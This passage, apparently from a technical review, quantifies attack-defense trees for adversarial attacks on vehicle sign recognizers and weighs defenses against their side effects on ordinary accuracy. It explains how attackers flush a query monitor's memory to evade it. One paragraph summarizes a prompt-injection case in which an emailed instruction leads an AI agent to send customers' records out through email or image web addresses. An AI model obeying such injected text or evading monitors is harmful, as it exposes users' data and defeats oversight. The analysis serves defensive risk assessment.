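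Adversarial training therefore fails to stop about 3% of the Square attacks and 38% of the PGD attacks that would otherwise succeed. No single effectiveness figure fits both, so each attack needs its own leaf for getting past the defense. If A means that the attack would succeed without the defense D, and B means that it also works despite D, the attack succeeds when A ∧ ¬(D ∧ ¬B) is true. With the defense on, this reduces to A ∧ B, which for PGD has a probability of 0.976 × 0.38, or about 0.37.

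A success rate also depends on how long the attacker can keep trying. When Eykholt and colleagues let PGD and Square Attack run until they succeeded, both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials, with and without adversarial training. The defense tripled the average number of queries PGD needed, from about 7 to 21, but raised the number for Square Attack only from 63 to 72, which is within the margin of error. The analyst should record the number of attempts allowed next to each rate, especially if the attacker can practice on their own car.

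### Attacks on the defense

An attacker who knows about a defense can design an adaptive attack against it. In the tree, this attack is a counter-node that blocks the defense, just as waiting until the crew has left blocks the inspection. Eykholt and colleagues tested one such pairing of defense and attack. An attacker searching for a misleading picture submits many near-copies of it, so the researchers added a monitor called Blacklight, which compares each new picture with the last 50 and raises an alarm if it is too similar to one of them. With both the monitor and adversarial training in place, the PGD attacker succeeded in 7 of 100 trials and the Square attacker in 13.

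The attackers then submitted harmless pictures between the attack queries to push the earlier near-copies out of the monitor's memory. With 35 rounds of harmless pictures each time, they won 25 and 23 trials, and with longer gaps they almost always succeeded. If H stands for submitting these harmless pictures, the formula is attack ∧ ¬(monitor ∧ ¬H). H takes time and perhaps money, and the attacker must guess the size of the monitor's memory. An attacker who guesses too low triggers an alarm, and the defender can then block the account or make the monitor more sensitive.

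The monitor raised no alarm on 132,467 ordinary pictures and voice commands from three public test sets, but those were separate recordings. A vehicle's camera produces many nearly identical pictures every second, so a monitor of this kind would suit an online service better than a recognizer in traffic.

If testers used only attacks designed for an undefended model, the rate they measured applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Eykholt and colleagues note that earlier researchers broke most of the evasion defenses they examined once they adapted their attacks. Without an adaptive test, a cautious analyst still adds the counter-node and assumes that it works.

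### Letting the attacker switch

A defense on one route helps little if the attacker has another that works nearly as well. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) gives an example from an attack tree for OpenClaw, an AI agent that reads email, runs commands and sends messages for its user. A malicious customer emails hidden instructions that make the agent look up other customers' records and send them out. Running the agent's commands in an isolated environment without network access blocks one way to send the data, but the risk stays at 9, "very high". The agent can still email the data or put it in the web address of an image that the user's messaging app loads automatically. The risk falls to 3 only when the defender also restricts email recipients and cleans these web addresses.

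Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, show the same effect in an attack-defense tree for a hospital assistant built on a language model. They rate each step with a standard security score in which higher means easier for the attacker. Of five ways to gain control of what reaches the model, hijacking a user's computer is the easiest, at 3.89, and the next two score 2.84. Protecting users' computers lowers that route's score to 1.62, but the attacker can then choose a route that scores 2.84. Protecting all five lowers the highest score to 1.62.

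An attacker may also switch from causing one kind of collision to another. In three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the system stored a detected sign until the car had passed it, even if the sign disappeared for a minute. Suppose a vehicle's approach to a sign is divided into *m* stretches, each long enough for the system to store a detection, and an attack works in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others. A hiding attack must work in every stretch, so it succeeds with probability *x*<sup>m</sup>. An appearing attack has to work in only one, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>m</sup>. With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

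Using formulas of this kind and measurements from printed signs, Wang and colleagues estimated one published attack method's success rate against six models that the attacker had not used to design it. The estimate was 12.4% for the hiding version and 64.2% for the appearing version. Such a memory therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get a vehicle to drive past a stop sign, but easier to make it stop without reason. In the tree, the memory needs an inhibition gate in the branch for missed signs and an AND gate in the branch for needless braking. The memory presumably also preserves accidental misreadings, such as a stop sign detected on a billboard.

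### A tree for evasion attacks

Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, built a tree that combines measured error rates with estimates of ordinary attack steps. They first list the attack methods and their properties, then write scenarios that use every method, and finally turn each scenario into a branch and merge the shared parts. The tree has seven types of node and two calculations, the probability that an attack succeeds and the smallest number of queries it requires:

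| Node | What it represents | Attack probability | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The attacker's goal | Weighted sum of its children | Smallest value among its children |
| Attribute | A property of the attack, such as physical or digital | Weighted sum of its children | Smallest value among its children |
| Scenario | One complete way to attack | Method list × step list | Method list + step list |
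| Method list | The methods that fit the scenario | Largest value in the list | Smallest value in the list |
| Method | One way to generate a misleading input | Error rate × frequency | Queries the method needs |
| Step list | All other steps of the scenario | Product of the steps | Sum of the steps |
| Step | One conventional step, such as placing a sticker | Assigned probability | Queries the step needs |

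The error rate comes from an experiment. The frequency is 0.9 if a public software library includes the method and 0.7 otherwise, which reflects how easy the method is to obtain. The weights on the branches below a root or attribute node represent how often attackers choose each branch. White-box attacks need no queries, so the query calculation excludes them.

Suppose a sticker method from outside the library fools a recognizer on 80% of pictures, and the attacker must also obtain the model and place the sticker, each with probability 0.1. The scenario's probability is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0056. Under a white-box node with a weight of 0.1, it contributes 0.00056 to the node above.

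Yamaguchi and Aoki applied the method to classifiers for road signs, chest X-rays and fashion items, using 13 attack methods and 50 test images. For road signs, four methods and seven scenarios produced a tree of 68 nodes, with an attack probability of 0.0539 × 10<sup>−3</sup> and a minimum of 215 queries. The probability was 0.00858 × 10<sup>−3</sup> for the X-rays and 1.05 × 10<sup>−3</sup> for the fashion items. They then recalculated the fashion tree with several defenses:

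| Defense | Attack probability (× 10<sup>−3</sup>) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 |
| Less data for training a proxy model | 1.04 |
| Harder access for queries | 0.538 |
| Query limit | 0.0279 |
| Adversarial training and harder access | 0.795 |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 0.0131 |

Adversarial training raised the attack probability by half. It prevented the white-box attacks and reduced the error rates of most proxy methods to zero, but it made one query method more successful. Query attacks were the easiest route in this tree, so this outweighed the improvements.

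Blocking accounts that made more than 50 queries eliminated the attacks that searched for a misleading picture through queries, because all of them needed more than 50. It left the white-box and proxy attacks. The black-box scenario with the fewest queries stayed within the limit, using 50 to learn which answers the model could give before training a proxy.

The table also lets us separate the two effects of adversarial training. The query limit removes the query attacks, so the remaining risk of 0.0279 must come from the other routes, and the query attacks account for about 1.02 when there is no limit. Adversarial training cuts the risk from the other routes by roughly half, to 0.0131, but raises the risk from query attacks by about half, to about 1.57. The increase outweighs the reduction because the risk from query attacks was already over 30 times as large. Adversarial training is therefore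 worth adding to the query limit, but it raises the total risk if there is no limit.

Under the theorem in the previous section, switching on a defense can never help the attacker in an attack-defense tree. The theorem does not apply here because the researchers remeasured the error rates for the retrained model, so the leaves changed along with the defense. To show both settings in one tree, an analyst needs two leaves for the query attack, one for its success on the original model (B0) and one for its success on the retrained model (B1). The formula is (B0 ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B1 ∧ D), which has the same form as the side-effect formula.

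### What the figures can support

The error rates are imprecise because they are based on 50 images. An attack that fools the retrained model on none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. This matters for the proxy attacks because they are the ones that remain after the query limit is applied.

The assigned values have an even larger influence. Yamaguchi and Aoki gave each conventional step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. The probability of a scenario with two such steps can change by a factor of 100 depending on the analyst's choice, while the best combination of defenses changed the total by a factor of about 80. The comparison between defenses is more reliable than the absolute figures because many of the assigned values are the same in every row. But it still depends on the branch weights, which were 0.6 for query attacks, 0.3 for proxy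 attacks and 0.1 for white-box attacks where all three were possible.

These weights also stay the same when a defense closes a branch. After the query limit, 60% of the attackers in those parts of the tree still attempt query attacks and fail. If they all switched to proxy attacks, the proxy weight would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and the remaining probability could triple to 0.084 × 10<sup>−3</sup>. The query limit would then reduce the risk about 13-fold instead of 37-fold. An attacker who always chose the best remaining route could do even better, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component.

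Finally, the tree has no branch for errors on unattacked inputs. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean inputs, and a query limit can lock out honest customers, but neither effect can raise the tree's total. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, makes the common recommendation to limit the number and frequency of inputs. Such limits make sense for an online shop, but a road-sign recognizer that reads 20 pictures a second reaches the 215-query minimum in 11 seconds of ordinary driving, and a vehicle cannot stop reading signs at that point.

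### Do attacks on models overstate the threat?

A high success rate against a model is weak evidence of how often someone will manage to attack the system that contains it. Eykholt and colleagues argue that most published evasion attacks leave out the steps an attacker must take to reach the model. Their example is a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, is assumed to have full access to the detection model. In one version, the attacker also knows 30% of a week's record accesses, or about 24,700. A physician who sees 20 patients every day of the week observes about 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access but could also bypass the model entirely.

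Tests on real cars support part of this argument. Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding methods, each designed on two models, against the stop-sign or speed-limit functions of four commercial cars. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models the attacker had not seen.

The two combinations that worked succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. An attacker who knows which car will pass can choose one of these methods, so the success rate to use for that car is close to 100%, although three runs at 5 miles per hour in sunshine are a small sample. Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory for detected signs may be a major reason for the many failures. Their stop-sign results fit this explanation poorly, because the car that was fooled had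 the memory, and no attack fooled the other car with a stop-sign function, which lacked it.

Others reply that the missing steps are often easier than they look. Banerjee and colleagues argue that an attacker can combine flaws in software, hardware and models, so that each attack requires fewer assumptions than it would alone. In their example, a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated access to neighboring memory cells, and this alters the model's stored parameters until the model misclassifies objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently misled a commercial recognition system in real driving, although the attackers did not know its internals.

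In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how a sensor error must pass through perception, planning and control before it has a physical effect. Many conditions along the way limit what an attack can achieve, but they also found 12 overlooked attack routes that exploit interactions between these modules, and confirmed several in experiments. Few studies follow an attack through to its outcome. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) mentions only a few recent ones that measure effects such as crash frequency.

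For the stop sign, the objection is strongest for designing the pattern, because obtaining a copy of the recognizer may be hard, and weakest for delivering it, because anyone can reach the sign. The analyst should therefore add each access step as a separate leaf and calculate the tree twice, once with estimates for these steps and once with all of them set to 1. If a defense is worthwhile in both calculations, the dispute doesn't affect the decision.

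### Trees with machine-learning defenses in 2025 and 2026

No attack tree published in 2025 or 2026 appears to quantify the safety side effects of machine-learning defenses. The two closest examples concern systems built on language models. Van hamme and colleagues include accidents that need no attacker, such as an agent corrupting customers' bookings by omitting a condition from a database command. But they model defenses as only reducing the likelihood of harm, never causing it. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the cost of every defense from 1 to 4, including extra work and inconvenience. Human approval of high-impact actions is rated 4, mainly because it requires staff, but the tree has no branch in which late approval harms a patient.

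The attack-fault-defense trees for Gridshield and satellites combine accidents with defenses but contain no machine-learned components. Outside the tree literature, *Amulet* (2025) is a software library for testing how a defense against one machine-learning risk affects other risks. It covers only security, privacy and discrimination, so an analyst still has to measure separately how often a defended recognizer misreads an ordinary stop sign.

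## Adversarial training and input preprocessing: errors on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training and input preprocessing affect every input, whereas a detector changes the vehicle's behavior only when it raises an alarm. A retrained recognizer processes every sign with its new parameters, and a filter alters every picture before the recognizer receives it. Any errors they add can occur at any junction, even when nobody has tampered with a sign, so their side-effect branches apply for as long as the defense is installed.

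### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss on the training pictures small. The loss L measures how far the model's answer f<sub>θ</sub>(x) is from the correct label y. Adversarial training uses the worst altered version of each picture instead. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, give an objective equivalent to this one for *n* pictures:

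min<sub>θ</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(y<sub>i</sub>, f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + δ))

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. The limit ε is the attack strength. On image benchmarks, it is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel, so 8/255 means a change of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The outer minimum represents the developers, who look for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. Computing the exact maximum takes too long for networks of realistic size, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD.

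The sum has no separate term for the unaltered picture. Training limits the loss on that picture, because it cannot exceed the worst loss around it, but does not push it as low as ordinary training would. A parameter change that makes the model slightly worse on clean signs and much better on altered ones improves the objective.

### Why clean accuracy can fall

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes one explanation from Ilyas and co-workers, who attribute the trade-off to features that help predict the class but are sensitive to small changes. An ordinary model uses these features because they make it more accurate. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them, so it loses that accuracy.

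Tsipras and co-workers constructed an artificial dataset in which this loss is unavoidable. It has one strong but imperfect feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 for stop signs and −1 for other signs 90% of the time, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of 100 independent weak features averages +0.2 for stop signs and −0.2 for other signs, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 58% of the time, but the mean of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

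An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 moves that mean from +0.2 to −0.2, and a model that relies on it is then right only 2.3% of the time. The same shift cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a model that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Its accuracy on clean inputs is 7.7 points lower than that of the model that relies on the mean, and better training could not recover those points without making it vulnerable again.

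Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the trade-off by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that a model misreads under the worst permitted change, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. In the paper's example, the inputs are points on a line divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighboring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust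 error is also 50% because no attack changes its answer.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. The first rewards correct answers on ordinary pictures, and the second penalizes differences between the answers for a picture and its altered version. A parameter λ balances the two, and larger values favor accuracy on ordinary pictures. The size of the side effect therefore depends partly on the choice of λ, which an analyst should record along with the error rates.

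*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) disputes that the trade-off is inherent. In both of the examples above, the attacker can make an input of one class look like an input of the other. To check whether this is true of real pictures, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between pictures of different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that distance was 0.212, while the usual attack strength on the same scale is 0.031.

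If different classes are at least 2*r* apart, an attack smaller than *r* leaves every picture closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Building it would require every possible picture in each class, but developers have only a sample. Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods, which generalize poorly from the sample. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clean and robust accuracy both improved on two datasets.

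*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from data. More data can still help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training, which adds unlabeled examples to the training data, removes the trade-off in the simple case of linear regression without noise. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, points to gains from 50 million additional images and from larger models.

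Whether a loss of accuracy on stop signs is avoidable may depend on distance. Close up, a red octagon differs from every other sign by far more than 8/255, so poor separation is no reason to accept a loss. At 80 meters in the rain, a faded stop sign and another red sign may each occupy only a few pixels and look almost identical, so some loss may be unavoidable.

### Clean and robust accuracy in current models

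RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These entries from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, as it stood in April 2026, are for an attack strength of 8/255, or very slightly less for TRADES. The last two columns apply the split by Zhang and colleagues:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
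|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 12.9% | 43.1% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.1% | 31.8% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2024 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 7.8% | 24.4% |
| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.3% | 20.0% |

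In the two rows that use the same network, WideResNet-28-10, robust training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raises robust accuracy by 67.7 points. Both accuracies rose from 2018 to 2024, which supports the view that much of the accuracy loss depends on data and model size. But the leading model still classifies a fifth of all images correctly only when they aren't attacked, and a stronger attack might raise that share.

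The trade-off is worse on harder tasks. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.67%, also at 8/255. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the most robust model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at the weaker strength of 4/255.

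Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones. The largest average accuracy loss, 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, is relative to the best ordinary model of any design, so it includes differences between architectures. An analyst needs the loss between models of the same architecture. Where Bunzel found a published figure for an exact match, that loss averaged 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, at the attack strengths given above.

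Even this loss depends on the baseline. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, whereas the copy on RobustBench reaches 94.78%, so the 2024 model with 20 million synthetic images has lost either 3.8 or 2.6 points. That model also had training data that neither baseline did, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy. The comparison is cleanest when developers train both the ordinary and the robust model themselves on the same images.

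Robust accuracy also means little unless the attack strength is given. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained on a mixture of attack strengths falls from 94.19% without an attack to 88.98% at 1/255, 82.62% at 2/255, 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255.

None of these figures applies to a leaf that represents a sticker attack. The benchmarks let the attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels completely, and a model that resists one attack can fail against the other.

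### Robots trained to resist attacks

Lechner and colleagues asked in 2021 what the lost accuracy does to a machine that moves. Their robot followed a person around and used two networks. One watched for hand gestures that switch the following on or off, and the other turned lidar scans into motor commands. They tested each version in seven standard scenarios:

| Gesture network, training strength | Clean validation accuracy | Gestures misread in the scenarios |
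|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 |

The first 5.6 points of lost accuracy did not increase the number of errors, but the next 20.9 points increased it ninefold. The ordinary network and the retrained network with the same total made two errors each, but in different scenarios. The ordinary one failed when the robot moved back and forth and when it should have stayed idle, and the retrained one failed when the person wore a surgical mask and when they summoned the robot out of a garage. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a retrained network can fail in new scenarios even when its error total is unchanged.

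For the lidar network, the researchers used a stricter method related to adversarial training. They specified sets of scans in which an obstacle is right in front of the robot and trained the network until it provably followed the rule of never driving forward on those scans. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker could make it drive toward a large object 10 centimeters away. The protected networks were immune to this attack but completed only five, four and none of the scenarios as the rule became stricter. Under the mildest rule, the robot failed to drive around boxes and through a narrow hallway.

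Lechner and colleagues distinguish between transient errors, which affect isolated inputs, conditional errors, which affect a whole range of situations, and systematic errors, which affect all inputs. They classify the gesture network's errors, which were spread across the scenarios, as transient. The lidar network's errors were conditional. Under the two milder rules, they happened only while the robot was moving forward, close to the situations that the rule covered, and any scenario that caused a failure under a milder rule also caused one under the stricter rules. Their theory predicts this, since training limits the loss only inside the specified sets.

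A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested whether newer methods removed the problem. The researchers trained 456 models, using larger networks, smoother activation functions and vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. One task was steering a simulated car from camera images. The networks learned from summer and winter drives, and the researchers tested each network in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions, with 100 runs in each. They counted a crash whenever the car left the road.

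Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. After training against strong attacks, no network drove safely even in these familiar conditions, though the larger network and the vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made all networks worse in unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. This conditional error occurs without an attacker, and a test in summer would not have shown its full extent.

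The gesture results were more encouraging. A ResNet50 with ordinary training, the type of network used in 2021, classified 93.5% of newly collected pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.3% on a separate validation set. The largest vision transformer, trained with disturbances to both its parameters and the pictures, classified 88.9% of the new pictures correctly and had 89.7% robust accuracy. Its accuracy on the new pictures was 5.2 points below that of the best network with ordinary training, but 3 points above the 85.9% that the same transformer reached with ordinary training.

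Lechner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the harm to clean accuracy outweighs the added robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving results support their caution, but the transformer's gesture results do not fit a ratio that large. Their conclusion also leaves out how often attacks occur.

### Stop-sign detectors since then

More recent experiments with object detectors, which locate signs as well as classify them, found smaller average losses. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, compared several defenses on YOLO-small, a fast detector, using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes of objects. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The first two columns are for pictures without an attack:

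| Defense | Recall | Precision | Running time (undefended = 1) | Success of sticker attack | Success of smooth-textured sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 66.6% | 1 | 72.8% | 37.5% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 50.3% | 63.4% | 1 | 19.0% | 9.3% |
| JPEG compression | 49.2% | 65.6% | 6.7 | 75.1% | 36.0% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 43.6% | 61.3% | 1.1 | 52.1% | 41.4% |
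| Segment and Complete | 51.3% | 66.7% | 5.6 | 72.8% | 37.5% |

Adversarial training lowered recall by 1.2 points and precision by 3.2 points. The loss of precision matters for the vehicle because some of the extra false detections may be stop signs that are not there, which cause needless braking. The protection was also narrow, since patches that hide people still succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% against the undefended detector.

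Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, show that adversarial training can help or hurt a detector on noisy pictures, depending on the attack used in training. They retrained a stop-sign detector on one kind of altered picture at a time and tested it on others, including pictures with random noise, which cameras produce without any attacker at night and in fog or rain. The undefended detector found 63.1% of the noisy stop signs. Training on sticker-like patterns lowered this to 54.5%, while training on either of two attacks that change pixels along the model's gradient raised it to almost 99%.

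A defense against attacks can therefore increase or reduce accidental errors, even in the same condition. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the retrained detectors' training data may have included the same photographs with a different disturbance. If so, the loss after sticker training would be even more striking.

Chen and colleagues also tested a network from OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Without a defense, random noise shifted its average estimate by at most 0.3 meters. After adversarial training on a mixture of attacks, the network underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 meters away by an average of 43 meters on noisy images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved close-range estimates but worsened distant ones. However, at the same range, the retrained network's average error was below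 1.5 meters under each of the three other attacks, so the 43-meter error needs replication before anyone relies on it.

A vehicle can brake unnecessarily if it greatly underestimates the distance to another car. The stop-sign tree would not include a crash caused by this braking, because its top event covers only wrong responses to road signs. If retraining or a filter affects a network that also estimates distances, the analyst has to widen the top event or draw a second tree.

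### What filters remove and how long they take

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes isolated specks but preserves edges. Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels. Local gradient smoothing suppresses areas where brightness changes abruptly. Segment and Complete is designed to find the sticker and remove it.

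In the table above, JPEG compression left the sticker attack about as successful as before, because a printed sticker is too large for compression to erase. Segment and Complete had no effect. Wu and colleagues say this is because it was designed mainly for square patches with fine textures. Local gradient smoothing reduced the success of the ordinary sticker by 20.7 points, but it also lowered recall by 7.9 points because it smooths abrupt changes in brightness, which include the edges of real objects.

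Randomization resizes, pads or adds noise to each picture at random, so the attacker cannot predict exactly what the model will receive. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it made the distance network underestimate the distance to cars 60 to 80 meters away by 24 meters under random noise. Median blurring caused an underestimate of 1.9 meters. Distant cars and signs cover so few pixels that a small distortion can remove much of the information.

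Diffusion-based purification uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture. After purification, the stop-sign detector found 90.0% of the signs with sticker-like patterns, up from 83.8%, and 98.0% of those with random noise, up from 63.1%. The distance network again did worse, underestimating the distance to cars 60 to 80 meters away by 5.3 meters under random noise. A generative model fills in plausible content, which may differ from the actual scene.

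Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and co-workers proposed in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. It guarantees mathematically that no change of Euclidean length below σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* > 1/2 is the share of all possible noisy copies that give the same answer, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, this limit is 0.32 on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 in each of the three colors has a length of about 27, so the guarantee does not cover it. The noise can also hide the details of an ordinary sign.

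Processing time matters because the vehicle keeps moving. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 meters per second, and braking at 3 m/s² takes about 32 meters. If the recognizer can first read the sign 50 meters before the stop line, 18 meters remain for the decision, or 1.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds per picture for simple filters, during which the vehicle travels 0.3 meters. Their diffusion method took one to two seconds, or 14 to 28 meters, so the decision could easily come too late. Classifying 100 noisy copies one after another at 15 milliseconds each would take 1.5 seconds, which is also longer than the time available.

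The delay grows if the vehicle needs several readings. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the vehicle starts to brake only after detecting the sign in three pictures. Their undefended detector processes 66.9 pictures per second on a small onboard computer. If JPEG compression takes 6.7 times as long there too, three pictures take 0.3 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 4 meters. This delay may be tolerable. When the researchers put a patch on the stop sign and slowed perception from 20 to as few as 5 pictures per second, how often the undefended vehicle missed the stop depended mainly on its speed and much less on the picture rate.

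Running a defense only when it seems necessary saves computing time but can let an attack through. One version of the defense by Wu and colleagues starts when a tracked sign disappears for three frames in a row. In simulations at 20 frames per second, this version prevented all missed stops at speeds up to 35 km/h but allowed a rare one at 40 km/h. The version that runs continuously prevented them all. Waiting for three frames makes the defense less effective, so this delay belongs with the ways of getting past the defense. The side-effect branch should contain only delays that also occur with ordinary signs.

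### Why early robustness claims did not hold

A filter can appear to stop an attack without making the model more robust. Many attacks calculate how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If the system rounds the brightness first, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the attacker can't tell from the calculation how to change each pixel. Pictures that mislead the system still exist, and an adaptive attacker finds them by replacing the rounding step in the calculation with a smooth approximation. If the filter is randomized, the attacker averages the calculation over many random draws.

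In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote that none of the early defenses in a 2018 review had more than about 47% robust accuracy when the attacker knew the model. RobustBench generally excludes defenses that use randomness, except those with proven robustness, such as randomized smoothing, because its standard attacks cannot test randomized defenses reliably.

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench also lists the best known attack on each model. One network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer had 18.50% robust accuracy in the standard test and 7.40% under a better attack. Another network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks designed on a related model. A third defense, ClusTR, has 0.00% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 91.03%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary model with the same type of network. In an attack-defense tree, ClusTR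 would add a side-effect branch with no benefit to offset it.

Local gradient smoothing, a filter, had the same problem in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. Their smooth-textured sticker gave it little to remove, and the sticker succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it. Chen and colleagues designed their attacks for the undefended models and then applied the filters, so their results for blurring and diffusion do not cover adaptive attacks.

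### Drawing the two branches

Retraining and filtering can each make the vehicle miss an ordinary stop sign, and retraining can also make it brake for a sign that isn't there. The camera and attack branches stay as they were, so this outline omits them:

- Collision after a wrong response to a road sign (OR)
  - The vehicle crosses the junction in front of other traffic (AND)
    - T: crossing traffic is in the junction
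    - The vehicle does not recognize the stop sign in time (OR)
      - M: the original recognizer misreads an unaltered sign
      - Sign missed because of retraining (AND)
        - DT: the retrained recognizer is in use
        - N: retraining makes the recognizer misread a sign that the original reads correctly
      - Sign detail removed or decision late (AND)
        - DF: the filter is on
        - The filter interferes with the reading (OR)
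          - V: the filter removes a detail that the recognizer needs
          - Z: the filter delays the decision until the vehicle can no longer stop
  - The vehicle brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it (AND)
    - DT: the retrained recognizer is in use
    - G: retraining makes the recognizer report a stop sign that isn't there
    - R: a car is following too closely to stop

With both defenses in use, the new minimal cut sets are {T, N}, {T, V}, {T, Z} and {G, R}. None of them requires an attacker, and each contains two events, as {T, M} does.

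The leaf N must contain only the added error, because M already covers the signs that the original recognizer misreads. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the original's error rate and m<sub>1</sub> the retrained recognizer's. If the software treats the leaves of an OR gate as independent, the probability for N is:

(m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − m<sub>0</sub>)

For the small-photograph classifier that Eykholt and colleagues tested, m<sub>0</sub> is 6.93% and m<sub>1</sub> is 17.40%. The formula gives 11.2% for N, and the OR gate over M and N then gives the correct 17.4%. Entering the full 17.40% for N would instead give 23.1%, making the defense look much worse than it is.

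The formula gives a negative number if retraining reduces ordinary errors, as it did for some of the noisy stop signs. In that case, the analyst uses the same two-leaf form as for the query attack, (M0 ∧ ¬DT) ∨ (M1 ∧ DT), where M0 is the original recognizer's errors and M1 is the retrained one's. This form is always correct, but it doesn't show the added error as a separate branch.

The same subtraction applies to V and G. For Z, the analyst counts only the approaches in which the undefended vehicle would have decided in time. If the vehicle uses both defenses, developers should measure them together. Adding the separately measured losses could give a total that is far off, because the retrained recognizer may cope better or worse with filtered pictures than the original. Wu and colleagues found that shuffling pixels within small blocks reduced a standard detection score from 0.562 to 0.132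 for a detector not trained on shuffled pictures, while a group of ten detectors trained on such pictures reached 0.476.
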